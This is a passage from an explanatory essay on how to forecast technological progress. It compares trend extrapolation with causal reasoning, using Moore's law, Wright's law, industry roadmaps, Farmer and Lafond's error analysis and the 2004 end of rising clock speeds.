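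*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes another reply, in which Hanson denied claiming that there is "one true analogy" and said he had only warned against relying too much on "unvetted" concepts. The post recommends writing "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". One reader liked this because mathematicians similarly write "an algebraic closure" instead of "the algebraic closure" as a reminder that they have made a choice which may not be obvious.

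### Predictions without dates

Another commenter criticized the lack of dates. Someone who predicts that people will copy human minds into computers, but doesn't say when, can still claim to be right if nobody has done it by 2060. The commenter thought that a prediction nobody can refute deserves about as much respect as an unfalsifiable scientific theory. Yudkowsky called this an obvious problem, but said he could not produce numbers he did not have, such as a date when AI would start improving itself.

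The objection is fair for the arrival of such an AI, but weaker for Yudkowsky's claim that chip progress will speed up if much faster minds take over the engineering. That claim can be tested without predicting when the takeover will happen. If chips improve more slowly after the takeover than they did under human engineers, the claim is wrong. A small speed-up would be harder to judge, since Yudkowsky never said how much would count.

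People can give probabilities without knowing a date. The same commenter suggested imagining that someone has a million valuable tokens to spread over the next hundred years, and keeps only those placed on the year when machines reach some agreed level of intelligence. Each extra token is worth a little less than the last, which gives the person a reason to spread them out. How they divide the tokens shows roughly how likely they consider each year. A different reader argued that Yudkowsky needed some such estimate anyway, because somebody who expects self-improving AI next year should act very differently from somebody who expects it in 2100. A purely qualitative forecast may honestly reflect what the forecaster knows, but it is little help to someone who has to decide how much to spend and when.

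### Why Yudkowsky and Wallace could not settle it

Yudkowsky had said that he would trust the weak inside view over extrapolation only if the support was "sufficiently lopsided". Wallace asked how anyone could tell whether the support was lopsided, and which way it leaned. In the early days of computer-aided design, the support for a speed-up would have looked lopsided too, and Wallace thought it would have misled people.

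Yudkowsky understood why Wallace preferred the graph, but could not accept its prediction. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, chips become about a hundred times faster in ten years. Minds that run a million times faster than ours would do ten million years of thinking in that time, and a hundredfold improvement seemed to him absurdly small for that much thought. Wallace saw this as one more plausible argument of a kind that had failed before. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to take the disagreement any further.

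More data on chips would not have settled the disagreement, because Wallace and Yudkowsky agreed about the data and disagreed only about what it implied for a period when machines do the research. Wallace would give up the graph only for a method with a better record, which Yudkowsky's causal reasoning could not supply. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that applied to the new period, and he did not think the graph's record could provide it.

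They also could not appeal to a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which shows that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Wallace did not dispute the mathematics, but thought that real people rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't know how he and Hanson should reconcile their views if Hanson took Wallace's side, even if they respected each other's rationality as much as their own. Wallace wasn't surprised that they lacked a systematic method, and said he had none for settling every disagreement about the future.

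They could still have compared how well the two methods had done in past cases where their forecasts conflicted. Yudkowsky raised this in his original post, but could not think of a suitable case and wondered whether he just didn't know enough history. In a later discussion, a sceptic asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view did much better than chance. Another participant proposed collecting topics and dates, recording what each method had suggested at the time, and checking which turned out to be right. He noticed that this test would itself use the outside view, one of the two methods in dispute.

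Computer hardware is a good place to look for such cases because engineers published both dated trend forecasts and dated physical warnings. Readers of *Model Combination and Adjustment* disagreed about whether software developers had foreseen one such case, the end of the rapid rise in clock speeds around 2004. One developer remembered that basic physics had made the limit obvious to his colleagues. Another reader, who had also lived through it, remembered no such consensus among software developers and suspected hindsight.

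## The case for combining trend and cause

A forecaster can extend the curve, as Wallace did, and also ask what produces it, as Yudkowsky did. This is consistent with Hanson's remark that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He said that outside views rely on abstractions close to the surface, which are features people already know to be useful, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference.

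In computing, plotting the number of transistors per chip against the date shows only the trend. Plotting the cost of a transistor against the number ever made brings in something about the cause, and modelling the research budgets of competing chipmakers brings in more. Including more of the causes helps a forecaster judge when the trend might change, but it also gives them more to get wrong.

### Armstrong's test

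In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to judge a trend without a full theory of it. The forecaster imagines plausible changes to history and asks whether the trend would have survived them. If so, it probably has a robust basis and may survive future accidents too. If a small change would have ended it, the trend may be a coincidence noticed afterwards. Armstrong found Moore's law convincing but doubted Hanson's growth modes and Kurzweil's long series, which runs from the evolution of life to the development of computers.

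It is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped chips from improving exponentially. If Intel had gone bankrupt in its first year, other firms would have had the same silicon and the same reasons to shrink transistors. The trend also continued despite the failure of charge-coupled memories in the 1970s.

Hanson's series does less well. His date for the next transition comes from counting how many times the economy doubled in each era, and nothing in the model explains why farming lasted for seven doublings. If the industrial revolution had begun under the Roman Empire, farming would have lasted for about five doublings, and if it had begun two thousand years later, about nine. His estimate of how fast the economy will grow in the next era is more robust. If the farming economy had doubled every 1,800 years instead of every 909, the speed-up into farming would have been 124-fold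 instead of 246-fold, and the speed-up into industry 286-fold instead of 144-fold. The forecast would still be a doubling time of one to three weeks.

In Kurzweil's long series, the gaps between milestones shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed, intelligent animals might have appeared tens of millions of years earlier or later, or never. A shift of that size is far longer than the time from the first stone tools to the computer, so the smooth acceleration would probably have disappeared.

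The test depends on judgement about which changes are plausible and what would have followed from them. Anyone who says that Moore's law would have held without Intel is already using some causal reasoning, because the claim relies on beliefs about competition and demand. The test also covers only histories roughly like the real one, in which human engineers do the work. To learn which changes would break the trend, a forecaster needs to know what sustains it. The main candidates are accumulated production, coordination between firms, and competition.

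### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described how the labour cost of an aeroplane fell as a manufacturer built more of them. Later researchers found similar patterns in the total cost of many products. Wright's law is the rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = A × Z^(−w)

Here C is the cost of one unit, Z is the number of units ever made, A is a constant, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The cost of Wright's aeroplanes fell by about 20% per doubling, so w was about 0.32.

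Time does not appear in the formula. But suppose that production grows exponentially at a rate g. Cumulative production then soon grows at the same rate, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(gt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives:

C = A × Z₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

Cost now falls exponentially with time, at the rate wg. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call this Moore's law, although it concerns the cost of a transistor rather than the number on a chip. They credit the observation to a 1979 paper by Devendra Sahal.

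They checked it on 51 products, including the transistor, for which they had 38 years of data. Cumulative production of transistors grew at a rate of 0.582 a year, doubling about every 14 months. Their estimate of w was 0.849, which means that cost fell 44% with each doubling of production. Multiplying the growth rate by w gives 0.494, close to the measured rate of decline in cost of 0.498, a halving about every 17 months. This match does not show that production caused the decline, because any two quantities that change exponentially over the same period will fit a formula of this kind.

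A forecaster can separate the two laws only when production stops growing smoothly. Such periods are rare because cumulative production includes all past output, which evens out good and bad years. For DRAM, yearly growth in cumulative production varied only about half as much as growth in production itself. Lafond and colleagues found that the two laws therefore usually make similar forecasts, with similar errors.

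Their forecasts would differ clearly in a long slump. If transistor output stayed at its current level, then under Wright's law, with the figures above, the next halving of cost would take about two years instead of 17 months, the one after that about five years, and the third about eleven. An extrapolation against time would still give 17 months for each. Wright's law is therefore more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, provided that production causes the cost to fall.

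That proviso is in doubt. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may increase production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that fitting a curve to production alone misattributes to production the cost reductions that came from research spending. Similarly, *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports the economist William Nordhaus's argument that ignoring innovation from outside usually makes w look too large. For chips, learning from production is most plausible within a generation, as a factory's workers learn to make fewer defective chips. Making the next generation requires developing new machines.

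Price records do not settle the matter either. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) collects estimates in which DRAM prices fell by only 12% a year between 1991 and 1995, although demand from PC makers surged towards the end of that period. Over the next three years they fell by 64% a year. Wright's law implies that a boom should speed up the fall, but prices include profit, which rises when chips are scarce, so the slow fall does not show that the law is wrong. A proper test would need the manufacturers' costs, or a slump that lasts long enough for swings in profit to even out.

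### The industry roadmaps

Chipmakers depend on other companies for lenses, chemicals and manufacturing equipment, all of which take years to develop. A supplier that finishes a new machine too early may have no buyers, and one that finishes late can delay everyone. A date the whole industry believes in reduces both risks. If every firm plans for the next generation of chips to arrive in three years, it probably will, partly because of the forecast. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, noted that some people already called the law a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and the Computer History Museum uses the same phrase.

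Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating other firms. Intel could keep up the pace only if its suppliers did too, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established its roadmaps. But Moore told Mollick that he did not think anybody had planned their business around his 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be right if the law became a planning tool later. Mollick found that by the mid-1980s people closely identified the industry's pace with Moore's law.

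In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004) give a first-hand history of the early roadmaps. Both worked for SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, so they had reason to value the process. The first workshops, in 1987 and 1988, were meant to help American manufacturers become competitive again by the early 1990s.

In April 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government considered whether American firms could develop a process for making chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, ahead of existing forecasts. Their plan would advance the technology by roughly one generation. People in the industry generally thought that a faster schedule was technically possible, but wondered whether it was worth the money. The Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap of November 1992, from a workshop that Moore chaired, stayed close to the historical trend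 and put 0.12 micrometres in 2004. This suggests that physics alone did not set the pace.

The 1992 organisers extrapolated past trends to set targets for feature size and chip complexity. Eleven working groups then did the causal analysis, working out what each part of the manufacturing process would need to meet those targets. The planners also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allotting 35% to lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern.

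For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that complexity would go on quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the organisers could not agree on when or how the pace would slow, so they kept the trend. This is close to Wallace's argument for extending the graph, except that the organisers' forecast could influence the outcome. According to Spencer and Seidel, the US government used the roadmap to help set its research priorities, and SEMATECH organised its programmes around it. Spencer and Seidel also admitted that roadmaps are out of date, and by definition incorrect, as soon as they are written.

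The roadmaps cannot explain how the trend began, because it was more than twenty years old when the first workshops met. Mollick measured the density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, a period mostly before the 1992 roadmap, and found that density doubled about every 26 months. Firms also did not always keep to the schedule. The 1992 and 1994 editions both scheduled 0.18-micrometre features for 2001, but Intel was selling processors with features of that size in 1999. Shared targets did not guarantee success either, since the industry later missed the roadmaps' targets for clock speed.

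### Economic pressure

A firm that moves faster than its own roadmap presumably expects to gain from it. This fits the suggestion by one of Yudkowsky's readers that competition keeps the curve steady. Mollick gives the example of the race to make the 64K memory chip around 1980.

Five Japanese electronics companies had spent the late 1970s in a joint research programme, with the government paying 40% of the cost. For the 64K DRAM chip, they improved the previous generation's 16K designs. Most American manufacturers tried to get a head start on the 256K generation by introducing new techniques early, and ran into delays. The Japanese firms reached the market almost two years before the Americans. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

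The first firms to sell a new chip could expand production and cut their prices as their costs fell. This hurt latecomers, who had to match those prices while their own costs were still high. Mollick attributes the falling costs to economies of scale, which depend on how many chips a firm makes now, and not to accumulated experience, which Wright's law measures by how many it has ever made. If output dropped sharply, lost economies of scale could make each chip more expensive, whereas under Wright's law the cost would only fall more slowly.

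Mollick concluded that firms could not safely move slower or faster than the curve. He argued that before there was foreign competition, the American delays would have just postponed the whole 64K generation. This complicates Armstrong's verdict, because Moore's law looks secure in an imagined history without Intel but less secure in one without Japanese memory makers. Even without them, some exponential trend would probably have continued, perhaps with a longer doubling time.

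Prices also show that the schedule of new generations was only part of the story. Flamm started from a simple identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per chip) ÷ components per chip

In Flamm's simplified model, a new generation arrives every three years and halves the area of each component, while the cost of processing a given area stays constant. The cost per component therefore halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year. But between 1974 and 1995, quality-adjusted prices for memory chips and microprocessors fell by about 30% a year. Flamm thought his most likely error was assuming that chips would double in area with each generation. In the second half of the 1990s, the prices of Intel's microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year, which Flamm did not expect to last. A forecaster who knew only how often new generations arrive would have badly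 underestimated the price declines in both periods.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts overlap, since a competitive firm may follow a roadmap and also learn from production. Taken separately, they lead to different forecasts when conditions change:

| Change | Wright's law | Coordination | Economic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand falls for several years | Cost falls more slowly as production takes longer to accumulate | The schedule holds until the industry revises its targets | Progress slows once falling revenue forces firms to cut research |
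| The shared roadmap ends | No change if production keeps growing | Chipmakers and suppliers get out of step | No change while close rivals remain |
| One firm loses its close rivals | No change if production keeps growing | No change while firms keep to the targets | The leader can delay the next generation and save money |
| New generations become harder to develop | No change if production keeps growing | The schedule holds until members agree on a slower one | Spending rises and the pace holds for as long as sales can pay for it |

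A fall in demand is most informative if research budgets hold up. If firms keep spending on research and new generations arrive on time, but the cost of a transistor falls more slowly, that favours Wright's law. If firms cut research and progress slows while cumulative production keeps growing quickly, economic pressure is the better explanation. These cases are hard to distinguish from sales and transistor counts alone, because falling sales usually reduce both production and research.

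The end of the international roadmap is of limited use as a test because the industry mostly changed its shared plan rather than abandoning it. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which succeeded the American editions, published its last planned report in 2016, according to *Looking to the Future*. A broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it, and IEEE's *2023 IRDS Perspectives* (2023) shows that the new one was still active seven years later. By 2016 transistors had also become harder to shrink, and only a few firms could still afford the newest factories, so a slowdown after that date could have several causes.

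The timing of individual firms' progress would be better evidence than the average pace. If the ITRS had been coordinating the industry, suppliers should have missed chipmakers' schedules more often after 2016. If competition had been the main cause of progress, progress should have held up best in the markets where two or more firms could still make the most advanced chips.

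## How accurate trend extrapolation has been

An outside view in the original sense requires records of many technologies besides chips, and researchers have gathered them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs or prices for 66 products, including transistors, polystyrene, beer and nuclear electricity. They kept the 53 whose cost had fallen at a statistically significant rate, and asked how well each product's cost could have been forecast from its past costs alone. Here too, "Moore's law" means an exponential fall in cost.

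### Why errors grow with the horizon

One way to extend a trend is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and continue it. This treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling, and n(t) is a random shock. Suppose a shortage leaves memory chips 20% more expensive than the trend implied. Someone using the straight line expects the price to drop back to it, while someone using the random walk expects the usual rate of decline to resume from the new, higher price. In the random walk, shocks accumulate, so the cost ten years from now will include ten of them. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on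 average, especially over short periods.

The accumulated shocks are one source of error. If the yearly shocks are independent and each has variance K², then after τ years their sum has variance τK². The other source is the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from a limited record. An average of m past changes has an error with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives:

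variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. When the forecast horizon is longer than the past record (τ > m), uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the error than future shocks do.

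To illustrate the size of these errors with made-up numbers, suppose a quantity has doubled every two years, with K = 0.2 and 20 past yearly changes, and is forecast ten years ahead. The central forecast is five doublings, or 32-fold growth. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6, so the standard deviation is about 0.77 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.77) in either direction. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, actual growth has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 15-fold and 70-fold.

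With only five past changes, the factor would be 3.0. Over sixty years, the period Wallace had in mind, it would be about 22 even with 20 past changes. The central forecast for that period would be a billion-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 50 million to 24 billion.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, which means applying the method at past dates with only the data available then. For every product and every possible starting year, they averaged the five yearly changes in the latest six years of costs and extended that average for up to 20 years. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Six years is a very short record, and the average depends only on its first and last values, but using so little data let them make many more forecasts.

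Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the product's own recent volatility so that they could compare products as different as beer and transistors. Many of the 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, a tendency for good and bad years to come in runs, so that shocks cancel less often. They added a term in which a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. In the illustrative example, this widens the factor from 2.2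 to 2.8 and the range to 11-fold to 90-fold.

This explanation is open to some doubt because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated θ from the cost records, the average was about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors according to their tests. The records are too short to measure θ well, but the gap could also mean that drifts change over time in a way the model leaves out. The wider range is safer for forecasters whichever explanation is right.

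Forecasts over longer periods were slightly too optimistic. The bias was small enough to be chance up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast. Forecasts improved when they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which was the most that enough of the records contained. This suggests that most rates of progress were fairly stable, since old data would make forecasts worse if rates changed often.

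Farmer and Lafond showed that a forecaster can know in advance roughly how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. Some of their records contain breaks in the trend, and the errors they measured include the effect of those breaks.

### How computing compares

Farmer and Lafond pooled the errors of all 53 products and did not score computing separately, but their estimates of drift and volatility still show how well the method should work for hardware. The table shows the results of applying the simple formula, without autocorrelation, to those estimates for a forecast ten years ahead from 20 past changes. It includes solar panels for comparison.

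| Product | Average fall in cost per year | K | Central forecast after ten years | One standard deviation | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 39% | 0.24 | 148 times cheaper | factor of 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 90 times cheaper | factor of 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Hard disk | 44% | 0.32 | 330 times cheaper | factor of 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Solar panel | 10% | 0.15 | 2.7 times cheaper | factor of 1.8 | 5.8 |

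Forecasts of what computing will cost on a given date have larger errors than the same forecasts for solar, but forecasts of when it will reach a given price have smaller errors, because computing prices fall by a factor of 2.5 in under two years. Someone could therefore have forecast rather well when a computer would become cheap enough for some use.

Products that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship, though they had no theory that predicted it. For a product improving as fast as the transistor, the line gives a K of about 0.40. The transistor's actual K was 0.24, so its costs were unusually steady for a product improving that fast. DRAM was close to the line, perhaps because its price swings so much between shortage and glut.

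### Whether information about causes helps

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, which may cause costs to fall. If it does, forecasts based on cumulative production should be more accurate than forecasts based only on time.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. It fitted each formula to the data before a given date and scored its forecasts for later dates. Wright's law did best, and a plain exponential trend in time came close behind, with slightly larger errors over long periods. A formula that used only the current year's production, and so represented economies of scale without accumulated learning, did slightly worse over short periods. The data tested that formula only weakly, because few products in the database had sharp falls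 in output. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The formula that combined time with cumulative production did so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. It fitted past data well but then produced large, erratic errors, which usually means a formula has enough adjustable parts to fit noise. This bears out one of Wallace's worries about causal models. Time and production rose together in the records, so their effects on the decline could not be separated, and attributing the wrong share to each made the forecasts worse.

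Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a considerable advantage in their hindcasts by supplying actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. It was still only slightly better than the trend in time. Production added little in the computing records. For transistors, the standard deviation of the unexplained yearly change was 0.240 with the time trend and 0.226 with Wright's law. For DRAM, the figures were 0.383 and 0.380. For hard disks, Wright's law did worse, at 0.364 compared with 0.314.

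Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions in both directions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law far superior. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues in which costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. The second finding favours forecasting from time rather than experience, although patents are a rough measure of experience.

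In November 2026, it was still unclear which of the two laws would be better once production stops growing exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) called them the best statistical methods found so far but did not say which would be better in that case. Solar and wind power will soon provide a test. At the present exponential rate of deployment, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The time trend predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, assuming plausible deployment, predicts $12 to $15.

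Baumgärtner and Farmer also improved on simple extrapolation by dividing the cost into parts. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the rest of the cost of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, has not fallen. Extrapolating each part separately gives a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind power, which extrapolating the total would miss. This is still extrapolation, but it uses enough knowledge of the causes to recognize that the parts behave differently. Nobody can check the forecast for decades, but the same reasoning applies to any computer whose chips get cheaper while its power supply and building do not.

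A test from October 2026 used data much closer to computing. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They followed 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and defined each capability's frontier as the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached. They tried to predict when each frontier would advance by about 26% or more. One set of models used four measures of the frontier's own history. The other added twenty measures of the products on sale, competition between manufacturers and product turnover. The extra measures did not improve the forecasts.

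This result gives extrapolation limited support. Catalogues show what firms offer for sale, but not how much they spend on research, how much buyers would pay for an improvement, or how near a device is to a physical limit. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that information about demand might do better.

They also found that progress comes in jumps. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of the periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. A smooth exponential therefore predicts the yearly progress of any one component poorly. The jumps matter less over a decade, because Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that occasional large shocks mostly increase the errors of short-range forecasts.

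### Extrapolation against experts

People who reject extrapolation usually trust experts, who know about ongoing research and problems that have not yet affected prices. The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six technologies for which experts had already given ranges of future costs. They used the data available at various past dates to extrapolate costs against either time or cumulative production, then compared the experts' forecasts and the extrapolations with actual costs in 2019.

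The statistical forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved. For 2030, experts again tended to give narrower ranges than the statistical methods. Overconfidence therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, and the error formula is useful because forecasters who use it have to state how much uncertainty the past data leaves.

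Both methods also underestimated progress in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes had altered the energy sector. If so, the causes of progress changed and costs departed from the trend, in a direction that somebody reasoning from the new policies might have predicted. The experts could have done that, but on the whole their forecasts were still less accurate than trend extrapolation. CMCC reports that the researchers warned against generalising, since they had only six related technologies and horizons of at most ten years.

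Two other energy cases fit the pattern. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasts of battery prices were too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together predicted battery packs would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. The market price reached that level in 2024. The same article recommends a learning curve that fits the past data almost perfectly, with costs falling 28% for each doubling of production. But a close fit to past data is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast, as the discarded formula in Nagy and colleagues' contest showed.

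Experts may make better forecasts when they describe a technology instead of estimating its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, developed by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then convert these ratings into a learning rate taken from older technologies. When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method combines knowledge of mechanisms with a record of similar cases, and it is most useful for a technology too new to have a trend.

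An older, looser comparison covers computing. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel graded the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication met that standard, while no other field did better than about half. Albright's explanation was that people in 1967 could already see capability rising and costs falling steadily, so they could tell which applications would become affordable.

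That agrees with the table above, in which fast and steady progress makes dates easier to forecast. But Kahn and Wiener were experts using their judgement, so their success does not show that extrapolating from a graph would have been more accurate. The 80% figure is also rough, because the forecasts were divided among nine fields, with about eleven per field on average. And someone has to decide whether a vaguely worded innovation has arrived. The overall score seems robust, though, because Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list himself and gave it 49%.

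*Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, has published lists of breakthrough technologies that also turned out to be poor forecasts. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to scientific advances, and that forecasters would do better to watch components that are already improving quickly, such as integrated circuits. Albright gives the same advice, which assumes that the improvement will continue.

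### What the records leave out

The 53 products are not a fair sample of technologies. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database behind their study and its predecessor came largely from published learning curves, and people seldom publish a learning curve for something that never got cheaper. A technology that failed after three years leaves no usable record. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from a consulting firm's 1972 book.

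Farmer and Lafond then removed another 13 products, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from each product's full record, which someone forecasting the cost of nuclear electricity in 1970 would not have had. The measured errors therefore apply best to technologies like the transistor, whose costs had clearly been falling for a long time, and probably understate the risk of extending a new trend.

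Long forecasts are nearly untested. Farmer and Lafond report that their results hardly change if they include every horizon up to 73 years, but most of their records are far too short to test forecasts that long. The transistor record covers 38 years. Every forecast more than 34 years ahead comes from a single product, American milk, whose cost fell by about 2% a year. The milk record provides very little support for a sixty-year forecast of computing.

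The error formula also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that several defensible models can give very different forecasts from the same rate of learning. The models differ, for example, in whether experience with one variant of a technology makes the others cheaper. The choice of model adds to the uncertainty from the shocks and the estimated drift.

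Computing has already had a break in trend much larger than would be expected from the formula. Moore's original trend, extended from 1975, would have overestimated the number of components on a chip in 1985 by a factor of about 30, whereas two standard deviations in the illustrative example are a factor of eight, even after allowing for autocorrelation. Some other computing trends have also broken, including clock speed. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes, extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

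These contests compared extrapolation with production curves, market indicators and experts' estimates, and they show that extrapolation is hard to beat with those methods over periods of up to about 20 years. None of them included a forecast built from the physics of a device. Wallace could fairly cite these results as the kind of record he wanted a rival method to have. They are a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, because human researchers developed all 53 products.

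## When physics and the graph disagreed

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked for a past case in which extrapolation and causal reasoning had clashed and could not think of one, although a good example had occurred only four years earlier. Processor clock speeds had climbed steeply throughout the 1990s, and Intel and the industry's roadmap both projected further increases. But Intel's own engineers had calculated that chips built this way would become far too hot, and the climb ended in 2004. In other cases the trend won, as people predicted on physical grounds that transistors would stop shrinking and engineers kept making them smaller.

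### How clock speeds rose

In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger, who led Intel's work on processor architecture, put the rise in the clock speed of Intel's processors at about 50-fold in ten years. He credited about 13-fold to better manufacturing technology and 4-fold to changes in design. An important design change was the deeper pipeline. A pipeline divides the handling of each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and the clock can run only as fast as the slowest stage. Dividing the work into more stages, each shorter, therefore allows a faster clock.

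Intel had been too cautious before. In 1989 its engineers extended twenty years of data to the year 2000 and predicted a processor running at more than 250 MHz. Intel's fastest new design in 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the forecast. Gelsinger told this story in the same talk, and it may explain why he was reluctant to forecast a slowdown. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years, as it nearly did in the 1990s, it would have risen from 1.5 GHz in 2000 to 48 GHz in 2010.

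### Borkar's power calculation

Borkar, whose 1999 comparison of Intel's processors had separated the causes of rising clock speed, also asked what the trends implied for power. The power a chip uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Borkar assumed that in each generation the frequency would double, the voltage would fall by 30%, the chip's area would grow by 25%, and the capacitance switched per unit of area would rise by 30 to 35%. Together, these changes would raise power by roughly 60% per generation. He projected that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. Some of Intel's chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate.

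Borkar argued that the trends could not all continue, and he did not expect anyone to build a 2,000-watt processor. He proposed limiting chip size. A chip 15 millimetres on a side could stay near 100 watts, and one 22 millimetres on a side near 200 watts. He did not predict that clock speed would be the trend that stopped.

Other engineers were making similar calculations. Corcoran (2001) reported a warning that the most powerful processors might use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 if nobody rethought their design. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Gelsinger warned that if designs did not change, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor within the decade and that of the sun's surface by 2015. Among other remedies, he suggested putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, which Intel did a few years later.

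### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling keeps heat under control only if the supply voltage falls along with transistor size. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must therefore lower the threshold too, or accept slower transistors.

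Below the threshold, the current does not drop to zero. It shrinks by a factor of ten for every S millivolts that the gate voltage is below the threshold, so the current that leaks through a transistor in its "off" state, with no voltage on the gate, is proportional to

10^(−V_T / S)

where V_T is the threshold voltage. Borkar took S to be 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 millivolts at 100°C. Shrinking the transistor does not reduce S, because the leak comes from the electrons' thermal energy: at any given temperature, some electrons have enough of it to cross the barrier that is supposed to hold them back. In a conventional transistor at room temperature, S cannot be less than about 60 millivolts. Every reduction in the threshold therefore raises the leakage exponentially.

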